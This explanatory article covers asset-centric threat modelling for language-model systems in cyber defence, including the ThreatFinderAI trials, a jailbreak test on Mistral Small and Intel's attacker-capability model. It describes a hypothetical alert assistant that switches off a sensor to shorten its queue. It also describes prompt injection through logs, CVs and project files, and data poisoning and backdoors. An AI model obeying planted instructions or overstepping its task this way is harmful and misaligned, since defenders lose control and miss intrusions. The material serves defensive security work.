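# Asset-centric protection and threat modelling for large language models in cyber defence

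## Assets, threats and risk in systems built on language models

Threat modelling means working out what could go wrong with a system and what to do about it, preferably while the system is still being designed. An asset-centric threat model starts with a list of assets, the things of value that the organisation needs to protect. Its makers then ask who or what could harm each asset, and how, and focus their effort where the likely damage is greatest. Engineers developed the method for ordinary software, and some government guidance now requires it. They have begun to apply it to large language models (LLMs), programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment.

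Cyber defenders use some of these models, mostly in security operations centres (SOCs), the teams and systems that watch an organisation's networks and respond to attacks. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity*, an account of the field in mid-2025 by CERT-EU, the emergency response team for the European Union's institutions, describes models that search logs for anomalies, draft detection rules for analysts to review, decode malicious programs and summarise threat reports. The volume of data is part of the reason to use models, but it also makes false alarms harder to manage. CERT-EU points out that even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% can swamp a team whose network produces hundreds of millions of log entries; 300 million entries would produce 300,000 false alarms. By 2026 many organisations had also connected models to tools. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on such systems,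 describes the typical workplace assistant as a model with access to other software and to a store of company documents.

A company's defence team might use an assistant built on a language model to read its security alerts. Sensors on laptops and servers raise several thousand alerts a day. The assistant reads each one with the log lines around it, looks up the team's notes on past incidents and labels the alert harmless or suspicious. It closes the alerts it labels harmless and opens a ticket for a human analyst on the rest. A credential, or digital key, gives it access to the log store and the ticket system.

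### The basic terms

An asset is anything of value that needs protection. The glossary entry *asset* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers tangible things such as hardware and intangible ones such as data, a capability or a reputation. The alert assistant's assets therefore include its server, its credential, the logs, the incident notes, the verdicts and the analysts' confidence in those verdicts.

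*Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems*, a master's thesis at the University of Tartu (Karagjaur, 2025), defines three properties that usually cover what an asset needs. Confidentiality means that only authorised parties can see the asset. Integrity means that it stays accurate and consistent, with no unauthorised change or loss. Availability means that authorised parties can always access it. The importance of each property varies by asset. Logs full of customer names need confidentiality above all, while a verdict is worthless without integrity.

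A threat is any circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* lists human error, equipment failure and natural disasters as sources of threats, along with hostile attacks. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat can exploit, and a control is a measure that makes the harm less likely or less severe. For example, an intruder might plant a sentence in a log that describes the break-in as routine maintenance. The planted sentence is the threat, and the vulnerability is that the assistant may treat text in a log as if its operators had written it. If it does, it closes the alert, and the company learns of the break-in weeks late. One possible control is a rule, enforced in ordinary code, that only a human can close an alert about the payment system.

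Risk combines how likely a harmful event is with how much damage it would do. NIST's procedure splits likelihood into two estimates: the chance that someone makes the attempt (or that the accident happens), and the chance that the attempt or accident then causes harm. NIST's glossary defines *residual risk* as the portion that remains after controls. Some risk always remains. A tired analyst may dismiss the alert, and NIST notes that attackers respond to controls by changing their target or method, so a rule that protects payment alerts may lead the intruder to attack the file server instead.

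### Business assets and system assets

The information systems security risk management model (ISSRM) is a set of linked definitions that researchers drew from existing risk standards and security methods. Its developers restate it in *An Integrated Conceptual Model for Information System Security Risk Management* (2017), a technical report from the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology. They define a business asset as information, a process, a capability or a skill that belongs to the organisation's core mission. A system asset is a component of the information system that supports a business asset, such as hardware, software, networks, people or buildings.

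ISSRM assigns the needs for confidentiality, integrity and availability to business assets, and vulnerabilities to system assets. An attack therefore targets a component, but the loss that matters is to the information or process the component supports. ISSRM's developers give the example of a medical laboratory, where the prescription for an analysis is a key piece of information whether it is on paper or in a database. The patient's need for confidentiality is the same in both cases, but a filing cabinet and a database have quite different weaknesses.

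For the alert assistant, a falsified verdict can do more harm than a stolen server. If a thief takes the server, the company notices at once. If the disk was encrypted and a backup exists, the company buys another machine and the verdicts resume within days. If an intruder gets the assistant to mark a real break-in as harmless, no equipment is missing and nothing looks wrong, but the intruder can move freely through the network. An inventory of equipment would record only the theft.

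The distinction also largely resolves an old disagreement about what to list as an asset. Shostack's *Reinvigorate your Threat Modeling Process* warns against calling a web server an asset simply because it appears in the diagram. It treats a digital asset as anything an attacker would like to see, alter or make unavailable to its owner. ISSRM lists the server as a system asset if someone can name the business asset that depends on it. One server may support the verdicts, the logs and the incident notes, while a single verdict depends on the sensors, the log store, the model and the notes all being sound.

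### Four places to start

Assets are one of four common starting points for a threat model. A team that starts with assets lists the verdicts, the logs and the credential and asks how each could be harmed. A team that starts with attackers asks who might want those assets, such as a ransomware gang or a disgruntled employee, and considers what they could do. Shostack doubts that "thinking like an attacker" is a skill most people can learn reliably, and suggests working from a small standard set of attacker profiles. A team that starts with the software draws the system and asks what can go wrong at each part. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Focused Approaches* says the company's own engineers usually work this way. A team can also start with a catalogue of known attacks and check each one against the design. Safari Books Online's *Finding Threats*, an extract from Shostack's textbook, recommends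 specific aids of this kind to newcomers.

NIST groups the approaches slightly differently and says they all consider the same factors, but in a different order. The starting point can bias the result and leave some risks unidentified, so NIST suggests adding a second starting point to catch them. Specialists still disagree about which factor should come first.

Teams that start from the software usually draw a data-flow diagram. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) lists four elements that all styles of the diagram share: external entities, processes, data stores and the data flows between them. Modellers then add trust boundaries, which mark where data or requests pass between parts they trust to different degrees. In a diagram of the alert assistant, the sensors and the analyst are external entities, the model and the code around it are processes, and the logs and incident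 notes are data stores. A trust boundary runs between the logs and the model because outsiders can get text into the logs.

Once the diagram is drawn, the team can check every element against STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat, each of which violates one security property.

| STRIDE category | Property violated | Example in the alert assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A program poses as a genuine sensor and sends alerts |
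| Tampering | Integrity | An intruder changes a stored verdict to "harmless" |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Someone closes an alert, later denies it, and no record settles the matter |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A ticket shows customer names to staff with no right to see them |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of junk alerts stalls the queue |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A user with read-only access gets the assistant to close alerts |

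The fullest catalogue of attacks on AI systems is ATLAS, maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. It groups attacks by tactic (what attackers want to achieve at a given stage, from reconnaissance to the theft of data) and then by technique (how they try to achieve it), and includes mitigations and real cases. EC-Council, a cybersecurity training company, says ATLAS now has 16 tactics, 170 techniques, 35 mitigations and 57 case studies; Jedrzejewski and colleagues counted 14 tactics and 58 techniques in 2025. Much of the recent work concerns LLMs and agents, according to MITRE's *Secure AI v2 release* (2026).

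The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a ranked list of ten risks in LLM applications. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the 2026 order. Prompt injection comes first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency (giving the model too much power). The other seven are risks from suppliers, poisoned data or models, runaway use of computing resources, misinformation, leaks of hidden context, flaws in embeddings (the numerical codes by which software searches a document store) and unsafe handling of the model's output. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third time running even though recorded incidents are fairly few, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). The ranking covers LLM applications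 in general, so it doesn't measure how much a false verdict would harm a particular company.

### Why language models strain the older methods

Jedrzejewski and colleagues observe that engineers built the established methods for deterministic software, in which a developer wrote the rules and the same input gives the same output. An LLM differs first in its input, because instructions and data reach it through a single channel of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a properly constructed database query never treats a visitor's input as a command, whatever that input contains. An LLM, by contrast, receives the operator's instructions, the alert and the log lines as one sequence and predicts the next fragment from all of it. A threat modeller can draw a trust boundary between the log and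 the instructions, but nothing inside the LLM enforces it.

Prompt injection exploits this gap with text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in material the model reads, such as an email or a log. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the screening model to approve it. Developers can lower the success rate by marking outside text as data, or by training models to give the operator's instructions priority. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate the problem, and advises designers to treat it as a residual risk. This means using ordinary code to limit what the system can do. For instance, a model processing a stranger's email should have no more power over the company's tools than the stranger would.

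An LLM's behaviour also has no source code in the usual sense, because training infers the model's rules from large amounts of data, whereas developers write the rules of ordinary software. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) gives this difference as the reason such systems are hard to explain and validate. A reviewer can find the line in a conventional program that closes an alert, but the equivalent in a model is somewhere among a vast number of learned values, called weights. Testing shows only how the model behaved on the inputs tested.

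This makes the data a target. Data poisoning means planting or altering data that a model is trained on or is later given, so that its behaviour changes. Poisoned training data changes the model itself and can leave a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Ordinary testing may never include that trigger. Poisoned reference documents don't change the model's weights. They affect retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents from a store and adds them to the prompt before the model answers, as the alert assistant does with its incident notes. Anyone able to edit those notes could add one listing a certain remote-control program as approved, and the assistant would then tend to dismiss alerts about it. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's classification, an injected prompt typically lasts for one session, while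 a poisoned document persists in the index.

Agents add a further difficulty because they choose their steps as they go. An agent is a model that makes a plan, picks a tool, runs it, takes in the result and repeats until it reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses. A threat modeller can map the agent's tools and permissions in advance, but not the order in which it will use them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the example of a coding assistant asked to help set up a popular project. The project's introductory file contains an instruction for any AI to download and run a program, and the assistant, which has a tool for running commands, may follow it. They recommend treating a model's output as code from an untrusted source, which other software must check before anything runs.

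Autonomous behaviour can cause harm without an attacker. Suppose the defence team lets its alert assistant adjust the sensors and asks it to shorten the alert queue. The assistant could do this by switching off the noisiest sensor. Nobody would have impersonated anyone or broken in, and the assistant would have used only permissions it held, so a team working through STRIDE could easily overlook this case. NIST's broad definition of a threat covers it. The most direct control is least privilege, which means giving each person or component only the access its task requires. An assistant without access to sensor settings cannot switch a sensor off.

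### Counting the value of the asset

Putting a value on the asset can reverse the order in which a team deals with threats. For example, the alert assistant might face two threats over one year (the figures are invented). The first is a flood of junk alerts that stalls the queue for a day. The team estimates an 80% chance of an attempt and a 50% chance that an attempt does harm, so the likelihood is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The second is text that an intruder injects into a log so that the assistant marks a break-in to the payment system as harmless. Here the estimates are 50% and 10%, so the likelihood is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. By likelihood alone, the team would deal with the flood first, because it is eight times as likely to do harm.

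A stalled queue costs €20,000 in overtime. A break-in to the payment system that nobody notices costs €2 million.

| Threat | Asset harmed | Likelihood in a year | Loss | Risk (likelihood × loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood of junk alerts | Alert queue (availability) | 0.40 | €20,000 | €8,000 |
| Injected text in a log | Verdict (integrity) | 0.05 | €2,000,000 | €100,000 |

The risk from the false verdict is now more than twelve times the risk from the flood. If the team requires an analyst to confirm every "harmless" verdict on the payment system, and this cuts the chance of harm per attempt from 10% to 2%, the likelihood falls to 0.01 and the residual risk to €20,000. The control is worth having as long as the analysts' extra time costs less than the €80,000 a year by which it reduces the risk. Even with the control in place, the false verdict is still a larger risk than the flood.

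These calculations rest on estimates, and NIST cautions that figures are much less rigorous when they depend on hidden subjective judgments. In this case the ranking would hold even if the likelihoods were quite inaccurate. Before any control is applied, the flood would rank first only if the chance of a false verdict were below 0.4%, rather than the estimated 5%. The ranking is much more sensitive to the choice of asset. A team that valued the €10,000 server holding the verdict, but not the verdict itself, would put the risk at €500 and deal with the flood first.

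## Designing from a catalogue of assets: a health platform, a law firm and Mistral Small

A team can rank threats by asset value only for the assets it has listed, and engineers new to language models may not know what to list. Two projects have tried to supply that list in advance. Researchers at the University of Zurich and the Cyber-Defence Campus, part of the Swiss defence procurement office, built ThreatFinderAI, a tool in which users draw their system with ready-made symbols and receive a list of threats to each asset. They tried it on a health platform and at a law firm. At the University of Tartu, Karagjaur drew a general map of a language-model system, attached 24 kinds of attack to it, and applied it to Mistral Small, a model from the French company Mistral AI that anyone can download.

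### From a labelled diagram to a list of threats

*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif et al., 2024) divides threat modelling into seven steps. The user first names the most important asset and the security property it needs. The choices include confidentiality, integrity, availability, authorisation (only permitted parties can use the system) and non-repudiation (nobody can credibly deny what they did). For the alert assistant, a team might choose its verdicts as the asset and integrity as the property.

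In the second step, the user draws the system, including every stage of the model's life. A firm that rents a finished model should still include the collection of training data, because an attacker could attack at that stage even if the supplier collects the data. In the third step, the tool identifies the assets in the diagram, and in the fourth it looks up threats to them in public catalogues. It uses a report by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, OWASP's AI Exchange and MITRE's ATLAS.

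In the fifth step, the user reviews the suggestions and keeps the relevant ones. The tool highlights threats to the key asset or property. In the sixth step, it looks up controls that fit the type of asset and the stage of the model's life at which the threat arises. A team that only wants a safer design can stop there. The seventh step expresses the remaining risk in monetary terms for managers who must decide whether the project is worth that risk.

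ThreatFinderAI adds 72 symbols to diagrams.net, a free drawing program, one for each asset that ENISA lists. Each symbol carries a hidden label that records what kind of asset it stands for, which makes the automatic lookup possible. Without the label, software could not reliably tell whether a box marked "notes" means training data or a server. Sharif (2023), in *Design and Implementation of a Threat Modeling Approach for AI-based Systems*, the bachelor's thesis behind the tool, took the list from an ENISA report of late 2020. ENISA sorts the assets into six categories: data, models, actors, processes, tools and environments, and artefacts.

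The lookup code printed in Wäspi (2025), *Design and Evaluation of a Large Language Model-powered Threat Modeling Approach*, is simple. It selects the threats whose catalogue entry names the asset's category, then flags those whose listed impact includes the property the user chose at the start. The match does not depend on the arrows that connect the asset to other boxes in the diagram. An assistant that reads logs containing strangers' text and one that reads only its own staff's notes could therefore produce the same list, and the user has to judge which attacks could reach each one. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues at Intel also record what an attacker can do to each asset, which narrows the list further.

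The last of the five steps in Sharif's original version was to determine, usually from known attacks, whether the system was vulnerable to each threat. The seven-step version replaces this with the user's own judgement of relevance.

### The health platform

The Zurich group tested ThreatFinderAI against a threat model that four specialists built by hand. It covered AISym4MED, a platform under development that collects clinical data and lets researchers share it and train models on it. Two specialists knew conventional security, one knew AI security and one was a data scientist. They had to gather possible threats themselves from industry reports and academic papers, and they found 44. ThreatFinderAI's catalogue contained 96 threats, including all 44.

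Seven other people then watched a video tutorial, received a description of the platform and built their own threat models with the tool. None reported any knowledge of cybersecurity. Two had master's degrees in data science and had worked with AI, three had bachelor's degrees in software or information systems, and the other two were a pharmacist and a lawyer. The specialists judged that four of the seven had found all the relevant threats. These were the two data scientists, one of the software graduates and, to the researchers' surprise, the pharmacist, who had struggled to identify the assets and reported little understanding of AI.

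This is decent evidence that a catalogue can replace some expertise, but the test was easier than it sounds because the catalogue contained every threat the specialists had found. A participant who accepted all 96 suggestions would have missed nothing, but would also have kept 52 threats that the specialists had not listed. The experiment measured what people missed, but von der Assen and colleagues do not report how many irrelevant threats people kept. They say that users must still discard some suggestions and that better filters would help. No comparison group worked without the tool. Their summary says that participants identified all potential threats, but only four of the seven did. They more modestly advise that people with a technical background can use the tool for a first pass, and that security experts should then analyse the result.

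The participants also completed the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire of ten statements that gives a score from 0 to 100, which is not a percentage. Their scores were 55, 70, 85, 52.5, 52.5, 75 and 45, an average of about 62. Usability researchers usually put the average product at about 68, so the result is a little below average, though Von der Assen and colleagues call it acceptable. The four people who found every threat gave the tool an average of 71, and the other three gave it 50. With so few people the difference may be chance, but a tool that confuses its users could plausibly also lead them to miss threats.

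### The law firm

The second trial concerned a language model at a working legal advisory company, which often writes objection letters for its customers. An adviser reads the case, and an assistant fills in a template with the customer and case details. The company already kept its customer records in a cloud service and wanted to know whether a language model could take over the drafting.

The company chose customer data as the key asset and confidentiality as the goal. An adviser would read every letter, so the company considered integrity less critical, and staff could still write letters by hand if the system went down. A cloud specialist then drew the design with the tool's symbols. The design connected the existing customer database to a language model on a second cloud platform and to an outside service that supplies case files.

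ThreatFinderAI found ten assets in the drawing. Filtering for confidentiality left four: customer information, case files, the prompt and the model's output. The company set the case files aside because they came from a third party, and looked most closely at customer information. The tool suggested six threats. The specialist excluded those that arise while a model is being developed, since nobody would train the model on customer data, and three remained. Customer data could leak to the model's provider through the prompt, the output could contain sensitive material such as copyrighted text or customer information, and a thief could steal the records from the database. The company already ran the risk of theft before it considered a language model, so only the first two threats were relevant to its decision.

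For the first, the tool suggested minimising or anonymising the data, controlling access to it and encrypting the connection. For the second, it suggested filtering sensitive fields, monitoring and retaining the output, and reviewing it by hand. The revised design therefore added software to remove personal details before they reached the model, logged all inputs and outputs, and required a person to review each letter. The company considered these measures feasible but not perfect. The anonymising software could fail, which might bring a fine and drive customers away. A reviewer could also overlook copyrighted material, and the owner might sue.

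The filters made the job manageable, but they also removed things that matter. The company had set the case files aside as not critical, but the possible lawsuit arises from those files, because a commercial service supplies them. Outsiders can also reach the model through the files. An opposing party could hide an instruction in a document so that the model leaves out the strongest objection. An adviser checking the letter would notice a wrong name but could easily miss a missing argument. Neither of the two threats the company kept covers this case. An asset of little value in itself can give access to a valuable one, so it is risky to drop assets by value before tracing what they feed into.

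A second demonstration has the same gap. *ThreatFinderAI*, by Von der Assen, Huertas and colleagues, models a customer-service chatbot for a fictitious company, inspired by an experiment at the telecoms operator Swisscom. It draws trust boundaries around the public website, the company's private cloud and the outside provider of the language model. The chatbot answers using company documents and posts from customer forums, which anyone might write. The threat the paper follows through to a loss estimate is again a leak of personal data to the provider, with the same control of keeping such data out of the prompt.

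### Checking the loss estimates by hand

In the seventh step, the law firm's experts estimated how often each harmful event might happen over ten years and how much one event would cost. They gave a lowest and a highest figure for each estimate, with a level of confidence. ThreatFinderAI then used Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values many times, to turn these estimates into a range of possible total costs.

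The simulation draws the size of a loss from a log-normal distribution, in which most losses are moderate and a few are very large. It draws the number of events from a Poisson distribution, which describes how many independent events occur in a period if their average rate is constant. After 100,000 runs, the tool reports an optimistic, an "expected" and a pessimistic loss. A fifth of runs fall below the optimistic figure, half fall below the "expected" one, and a fifth exceed the pessimistic one. The "expected" loss is therefore a median, although the term usually means an average. All amounts are in Swiss francs.

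| Scenario | Events in ten years (experts' range) | Loss per event (experts' range) | Optimistic | Expected | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection fine | 0 to 2 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 69,162 | 139,647 | 233,629 |
| Customer losses | 0 to 5 | 100,000 to 500,000 | 1,177,150 | 1,822,151 | 2,667,088 |
| Legal dispute | 0 to 1 | 200,000 to 300,000 | 0 | 292,027 | 582,141 |

These results do not fit the inputs. For customer losses, the midpoints are 2.5 events and 300,000 francs per event, which multiply to 750,000 francs. The reported figure is almost two and a half times as high, and the other two scenarios differ by a similar factor.

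| Scenario | Midpoint count × midpoint loss | Reported expected loss | Highest count × highest loss | Reported pessimistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection fine | 55,000 | 139,647 | 200,000 | 233,629 |
| Customer losses | 750,000 | 1,822,151 | 2,500,000 | 2,667,088 |
| Legal dispute | 125,000 | 292,027 | 300,000 | 582,141 |

A more careful calculation than one based on midpoints gives much the same answer. A log-normal distribution with 90% of its losses between 100,000 and 500,000 francs has an average of about 252,000, which is below the midpoint, so occasional huge losses do not explain the gap. If the experts were also 90% sure of at most five events, the Poisson rate would be about 3.2 and the average total roughly 800,000 francs. The pessimistic figures are even stranger, because in every scenario at least a fifth of the runs cost more than the experts' highest number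 of events multiplied by their highest loss.

The legal dispute offers another check. Its reported median loss of 292,027 francs implies many more disputes than the experts expected when they gave a range of 0 to 1 with 95% confidence. The median can be above zero only if fewer than half the runs contain no dispute. With a Poisson distribution, the chance of no dispute is e^(−λ), where λ is the average number of disputes in the period, so λ must be above 0.69. At the midpoint of the experts' range, 0.5, about 61% of runs would contain no dispute and the median would be zero. If 95% confidence means a 95% chance of at most one dispute, λ is only about 0.36, and about 70% of runs would contain none.

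The error probably lies in how the tool handles the counts. A Poisson distribution needs a single rate, but the expert enters a minimum, a maximum and a level of confidence. Von der Assen and colleagues do not explain how the tool converts these three numbers into one. They also describe the results as "annualized", although the inputs cover ten years. Lost customers would cost the firm about 182,000 francs a year if the table covers the whole decade, or 1.8 million if it covers one year. Using the midpoints gives 75,000. A small firm might accept a loss of 75,000 francs a year but abandon the project over a loss of 1.8 million.

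The order of the scenarios is much more reliable than the amounts. Lost customers come first, the lawsuit second and the fine last, whether one uses the published results or the midpoints. This order was enough to support one of the Zurich group's suggestions: letting customers choose between a cheaper letter drafted with a model and a more expensive one written entirely by experts, so that fewer would feel betrayed by a leak. Figures such as 1,822,151 are far more precise than the guesses behind them. Running the simulation 100,000 times removes nearly all the random sampling noise, but it cannot correct a bad guess or a faulty conversion. Von der Assen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove the estimates right, because there is so little data on AI losses. Anyone using such a tool should at least multiply the midpoints first.

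### A later version and an outside trial

Wäspi added a language model to ThreatFinderAI in 2025. The new version uses RAG over threat descriptions from OWASP's AI Exchange. It splits the user's diagram into its assets and searches for the threats most similar to each. In a second stage, a language model checks these threats against the diagram. The model, Llama 3.2, runs on the user's own computer by default, which is a sensible precaution because a threat model also describes a system's weak points.

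The older lookup remains available, and Wäspi left the asset definitions unchanged. During identification, the tool still displays only threats from its existing list. If the search returns "prompt injection", for example, the tool shows the listed entries for direct and indirect prompt injection. The addition can therefore help a user pick from the catalogue, but it cannot show threats the catalogue lacks. Wäspi compared several models and settings through interviews and concluded that the approach can be useful when a team has only a diagram.

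A test by researchers outside Zurich found several such holes. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied ThreatFinderAI and two other methods to a product of a small German software company. The product reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports for them, partly using language models. They compared the threats each method found with the nine applicable categories in the 2025 edition of OWASP's top ten.

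ThreatFinderAI covered four of the nine threat categories: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, poisoning and runaway use of computing resources. One of the two other methods covered the same four but tied them to fewer parts of the system, and the other missed prompt injection. No method produced a threat under supply chain, unsafe output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leaks or misinformation. The researchers were cautious in matching threats to categories, which may have lowered the counts a little, and they studied only one system.

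These gaps matter for cyber defence. An assistant that closes alerts is dangerous mainly because other software acts on its output, and two of the missing categories cover this risk. The catalogue's age may partly explain the gaps, since ENISA published its list of assets in 2020, before companies began to connect language models to their tools. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues point out that none of the methods has symbols for items such as outside software libraries, so nothing prompts users to think about suppliers.

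Seven members of the company's development team read a report on the results but did not use the tools themselves. They rated ThreatFinderAI above the other tools on all seven survey questions, including the effort it would take to use. One wrote that prompt injection "was a real eye-opener", and others asked for templates and a link to their ticket system.

### The Tartu map

Karagjaur began with published attacks, finding 24 variants in 13 classes across 45 sources. Only two were specific to language models: the jailbreak, in which a user gets a model to ignore its restrictions, and embedding inversion, which reconstructs text from the numerical codes that represent it. The other 22 came from research on machine learning in general. Karagjaur reasons that they also apply to language models because these are products of machine learning.

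The map follows ISSRM and has seven business assets and seven system assets. The business assets are the training data, the users' input, the stored codes made from that input, the model's parameters, the temporary data it produces while running, the owner's intellectual property and the development process. The system assets are the input interface, the model, the hardware, the software libraries, the supporting infrastructure, the training system and an overall processing system that contains three of the others. Karagjaur links each attack to assets of both kinds. For instance, a backdoor exploits the training system and destroys the integrity of the training data. On an accompanying website, visitors can click an asset to see the attacks on it, or an attack to see possible controls.

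Four of the attacks threaten two business assets each, which makes 28 links in all, 13 of which lead to the users' input. Karagjaur does not count the model's output as a business asset and includes it in a process diagram only to complete the loop. This would be a serious omission for the alert assistant, because its verdict is an output. A team that followed the map would protect the incoming logs and the model but would find no entry for the verdict, which it most needs to be right. Karagjaur links only one attack to the stored codes, and that attack reveals their contents. Karagjaur notes that tampering with the codes would produce wrong answers, but links no tampering attack to them.

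To test how well the map fitted a real system, Karagjaur compared it with the documentation and code of Mistral Small 3.1 in April 2025. Each system asset scored 1 if Mistral's product had a matching component, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for none. Six assets scored 1. The training system scored 0.5 because Mistral had published tools for adjusting the finished model but had not explained how it originally trained the model. The total was 6.5 out of 7, which gives what Karagjaur calls a completeness score of 0.93.

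The score is narrower than its name implies. It measures how many of Karagjaur's seven assets exist in Mistral's product, but not whether the product has components that are missing from the map. If a company gave the model a tool for deleting files, the score would still be 0.93. Karagjaur also did all the scoring and acknowledges that this may have biased the result.

The half mark led to a more serious mistake. Karagjaur classed threats to the training system, including backdoors, as inapplicable because nobody outside Mistral could see that system. But anyone who downloads the model inherits whatever went wrong in its training. Missing documentation is a reason to mark a threat as unknown, and perhaps to worry about it more. The Zurich group gives better advice, which is to draw the supplier's data collection even when it isn't visible, although the law firm later filtered out threats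 from that stage.

### Testing a control

Karagjaur also tested one of the 24 threats, the jailbreak, on the running model. The Zurich group did not test any of its threats this way. Karagjaur had marked the jailbreak on the map of threats to Mistral Small as the one that official countermeasures made less likely. Mistral offered a moderation service that could screen text, and an optional guardrail that adds an instruction to behave safely at the start of every conversation. The test covered the guardrail.

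Karagjaur picked 100 prompts at random from a public collection of jailbreaks and sent each to the model twice, once without the guardrail and once with it. The results cover 73 prompts, because the other 27 depended on an image that the test did not supply. Karagjaur read the answers and judged which were harmful.

| Result | Without guardrail | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 57 (78%) | 51 (70%) |
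| Model resisted | 15 (21%) | 21 (29%) |
| Partly harmful answer | 1 (1%) | 1 (1%) |

The guardrail stopped six of the 57 successful attacks, or about one in ten. This may overstate its effect, because Karagjaur tried each prompt only once per setting and a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The weak result is not surprising, since the guardrail is only more text and reaches the model through the same channel as the jailbreak.

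The exact rates apply to one model in the spring of 2025 and to attackers who type their own prompts. They are weak evidence about newer models, or about an alert assistant whose attackers can reach it only through a log. The more lasting lesson, from comparing the two halves of the thesis, is that a complete map of assets can show where controls should go, but testing is needed to find out whether they work. The map fitted Mistral Small almost perfectly by Karagjaur's measure, and it correctly included the jailbreak, the input interface that lets it in and the existence of an official safeguard, yet that safeguard failed against most of the attacks. The map's security requirements make the need for testing easy to overlook, because the one for this threat is "Resist jailbreak attack", with no figure for how much resistance is enough.

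A test result can also replace one of the guesses in a risk estimate. In NIST's terms, the guardrail cut the chance that an attempt does harm from 78% to 70%. If a company had put its yearly risk from jailbreaks at €100,000, the guardrail would reduce it to about €89,000, and the company would know to look for something better. The law firm could also have measured its main control, by running the anonymising software over a few hundred old cases and counting the names it missed.

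## Intel's method: what an attacker can do to each asset

ThreatFinderAI matches threats to the type of asset, regardless of who can reach it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues at the chip company Intel also record what an attacker could do to each asset. For example, an attacker who can copy training data can carry out different attacks from one who can insert a few lines into it. Intel's method compares the capabilities an attacker could gain over a system with those each known attack requires.

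The method responds to three difficulties. Companies spread the training, testing and running of a model across many systems. An attacker can combine weaknesses in different systems. And few companies build a whole model themselves, so most rely on data and models from suppliers whose work they can't inspect.

### Eight types of asset

Intel's researchers sort everything specific to AI into eight types. The examples here come from the alert assistant.

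| Asset type | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Everything the model reads before it answers, including instructions, retrieved documents and descriptions of its tools | An alert with its log lines and incident notes |
| Outputs | Answers, error messages and requests to use a tool | A verdict, or a request to close an alert |
| Output details | Explanations, confidence scores and sources | "90% sure this is harmless" |
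| Datasets | Data for training, testing or retrieval, with any labels | The store of incident notes |
| Model parameters | The weights, updates to them, and the temporary values the model computes as it runs | The weights |
| Validation or monitoring criteria | The standards by which people judge the model | A limit on how many break-ins it may miss |
| Validation or monitoring results | What the tests found | A report on the break-ins it missed |
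| Hyperparameters | Settings for the model's design, its data processing and its training | How far each training step changes the weights |

The outputs include the verdict, which Karagjaur's map left out, and a request to switch off a sensor. An intruder who read test results showing which break-ins the assistant misses would know which kind to attempt, but these results are easy to overlook because they seem like paperwork. The paper's list of example criteria repeats its examples of inputs, evidently by mistake, but its later account of how companies build a model gives proper examples, such as data quality rules and performance thresholds.

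### Nine capabilities

Security engineers usually note whether an attack would break an asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Intel's researchers divide confidentiality into four kinds of reading and integrity into four kinds of writing, but do not divide availability.

| Property | Capability | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Inspect | Read the whole asset |
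| Confidentiality | Partially inspect | Read part of it |
| Confidentiality | Indirectly inspect | Work out facts about it from its effects, such as response times |
| Confidentiality | Monitor | See whether and how often the system uses it |
| Integrity | Make arbitrary changes | Change any part, without limits |
| Integrity | Make limited changes | Change only a part, or only in ways that nobody will notice |
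| Integrity | Influence | Affect it indirectly, usually through a related asset |
| Integrity | Contribute | Add data without being able to read the rest |
| Availability | Withhold | Stop others from using it |

Contributing is the attacker capability that matters most for language models. In well-written conventional software, someone who can add a record but not read or change the others has little power. For example, a customer who posts a product review cannot alter the shop's prices. But a language model works out its answer from the whole input, so any added sentence may change what it does with the rest. An intruder who can cause a log entry may therefore influence the answer without seeing the team's instructions, the other logs or the incident notes. Similarly, a few examples added to the training data can change a model that also learned from millions of legitimate ones.

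Attackers can also get this capability easily, because a company takes in text from outsiders whenever it accepts email, publishes a web form or gathers text from public websites. Passwords on the document store don't keep that text out if the company's own software collects it and files it there.

A strong capability usually brings weaker ones with it, and the researchers set out which:

- Making arbitrary changes implies every other capability except monitoring. It includes withholding, because the attacker can delete the asset.
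- Making limited changes implies partial and indirect inspection, influence and contribution.
- Inspecting implies both partial and indirect inspection, but no form of writing.
- Partial inspection and influence each imply indirect inspection.
- Contributing implies influence and indirect inspection, but only over the attacker's own data.

Monitoring, withholding and indirect inspection imply no other capabilities. The list deliberately errs towards crediting attackers with too much, because it is easier for a defender to strike out an implied capability that doesn't apply than to think of every one that does.

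### How capabilities weaken along the way

Most assets consist of components, and controlling a component usually gives weaker control over the whole. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues give the example of a dataset with two sources. An attacker controls one source but can make only limited changes to its data, because people look it over while labelling it. The attacker has no access to the other source. The attacker can therefore contribute to the combined dataset.

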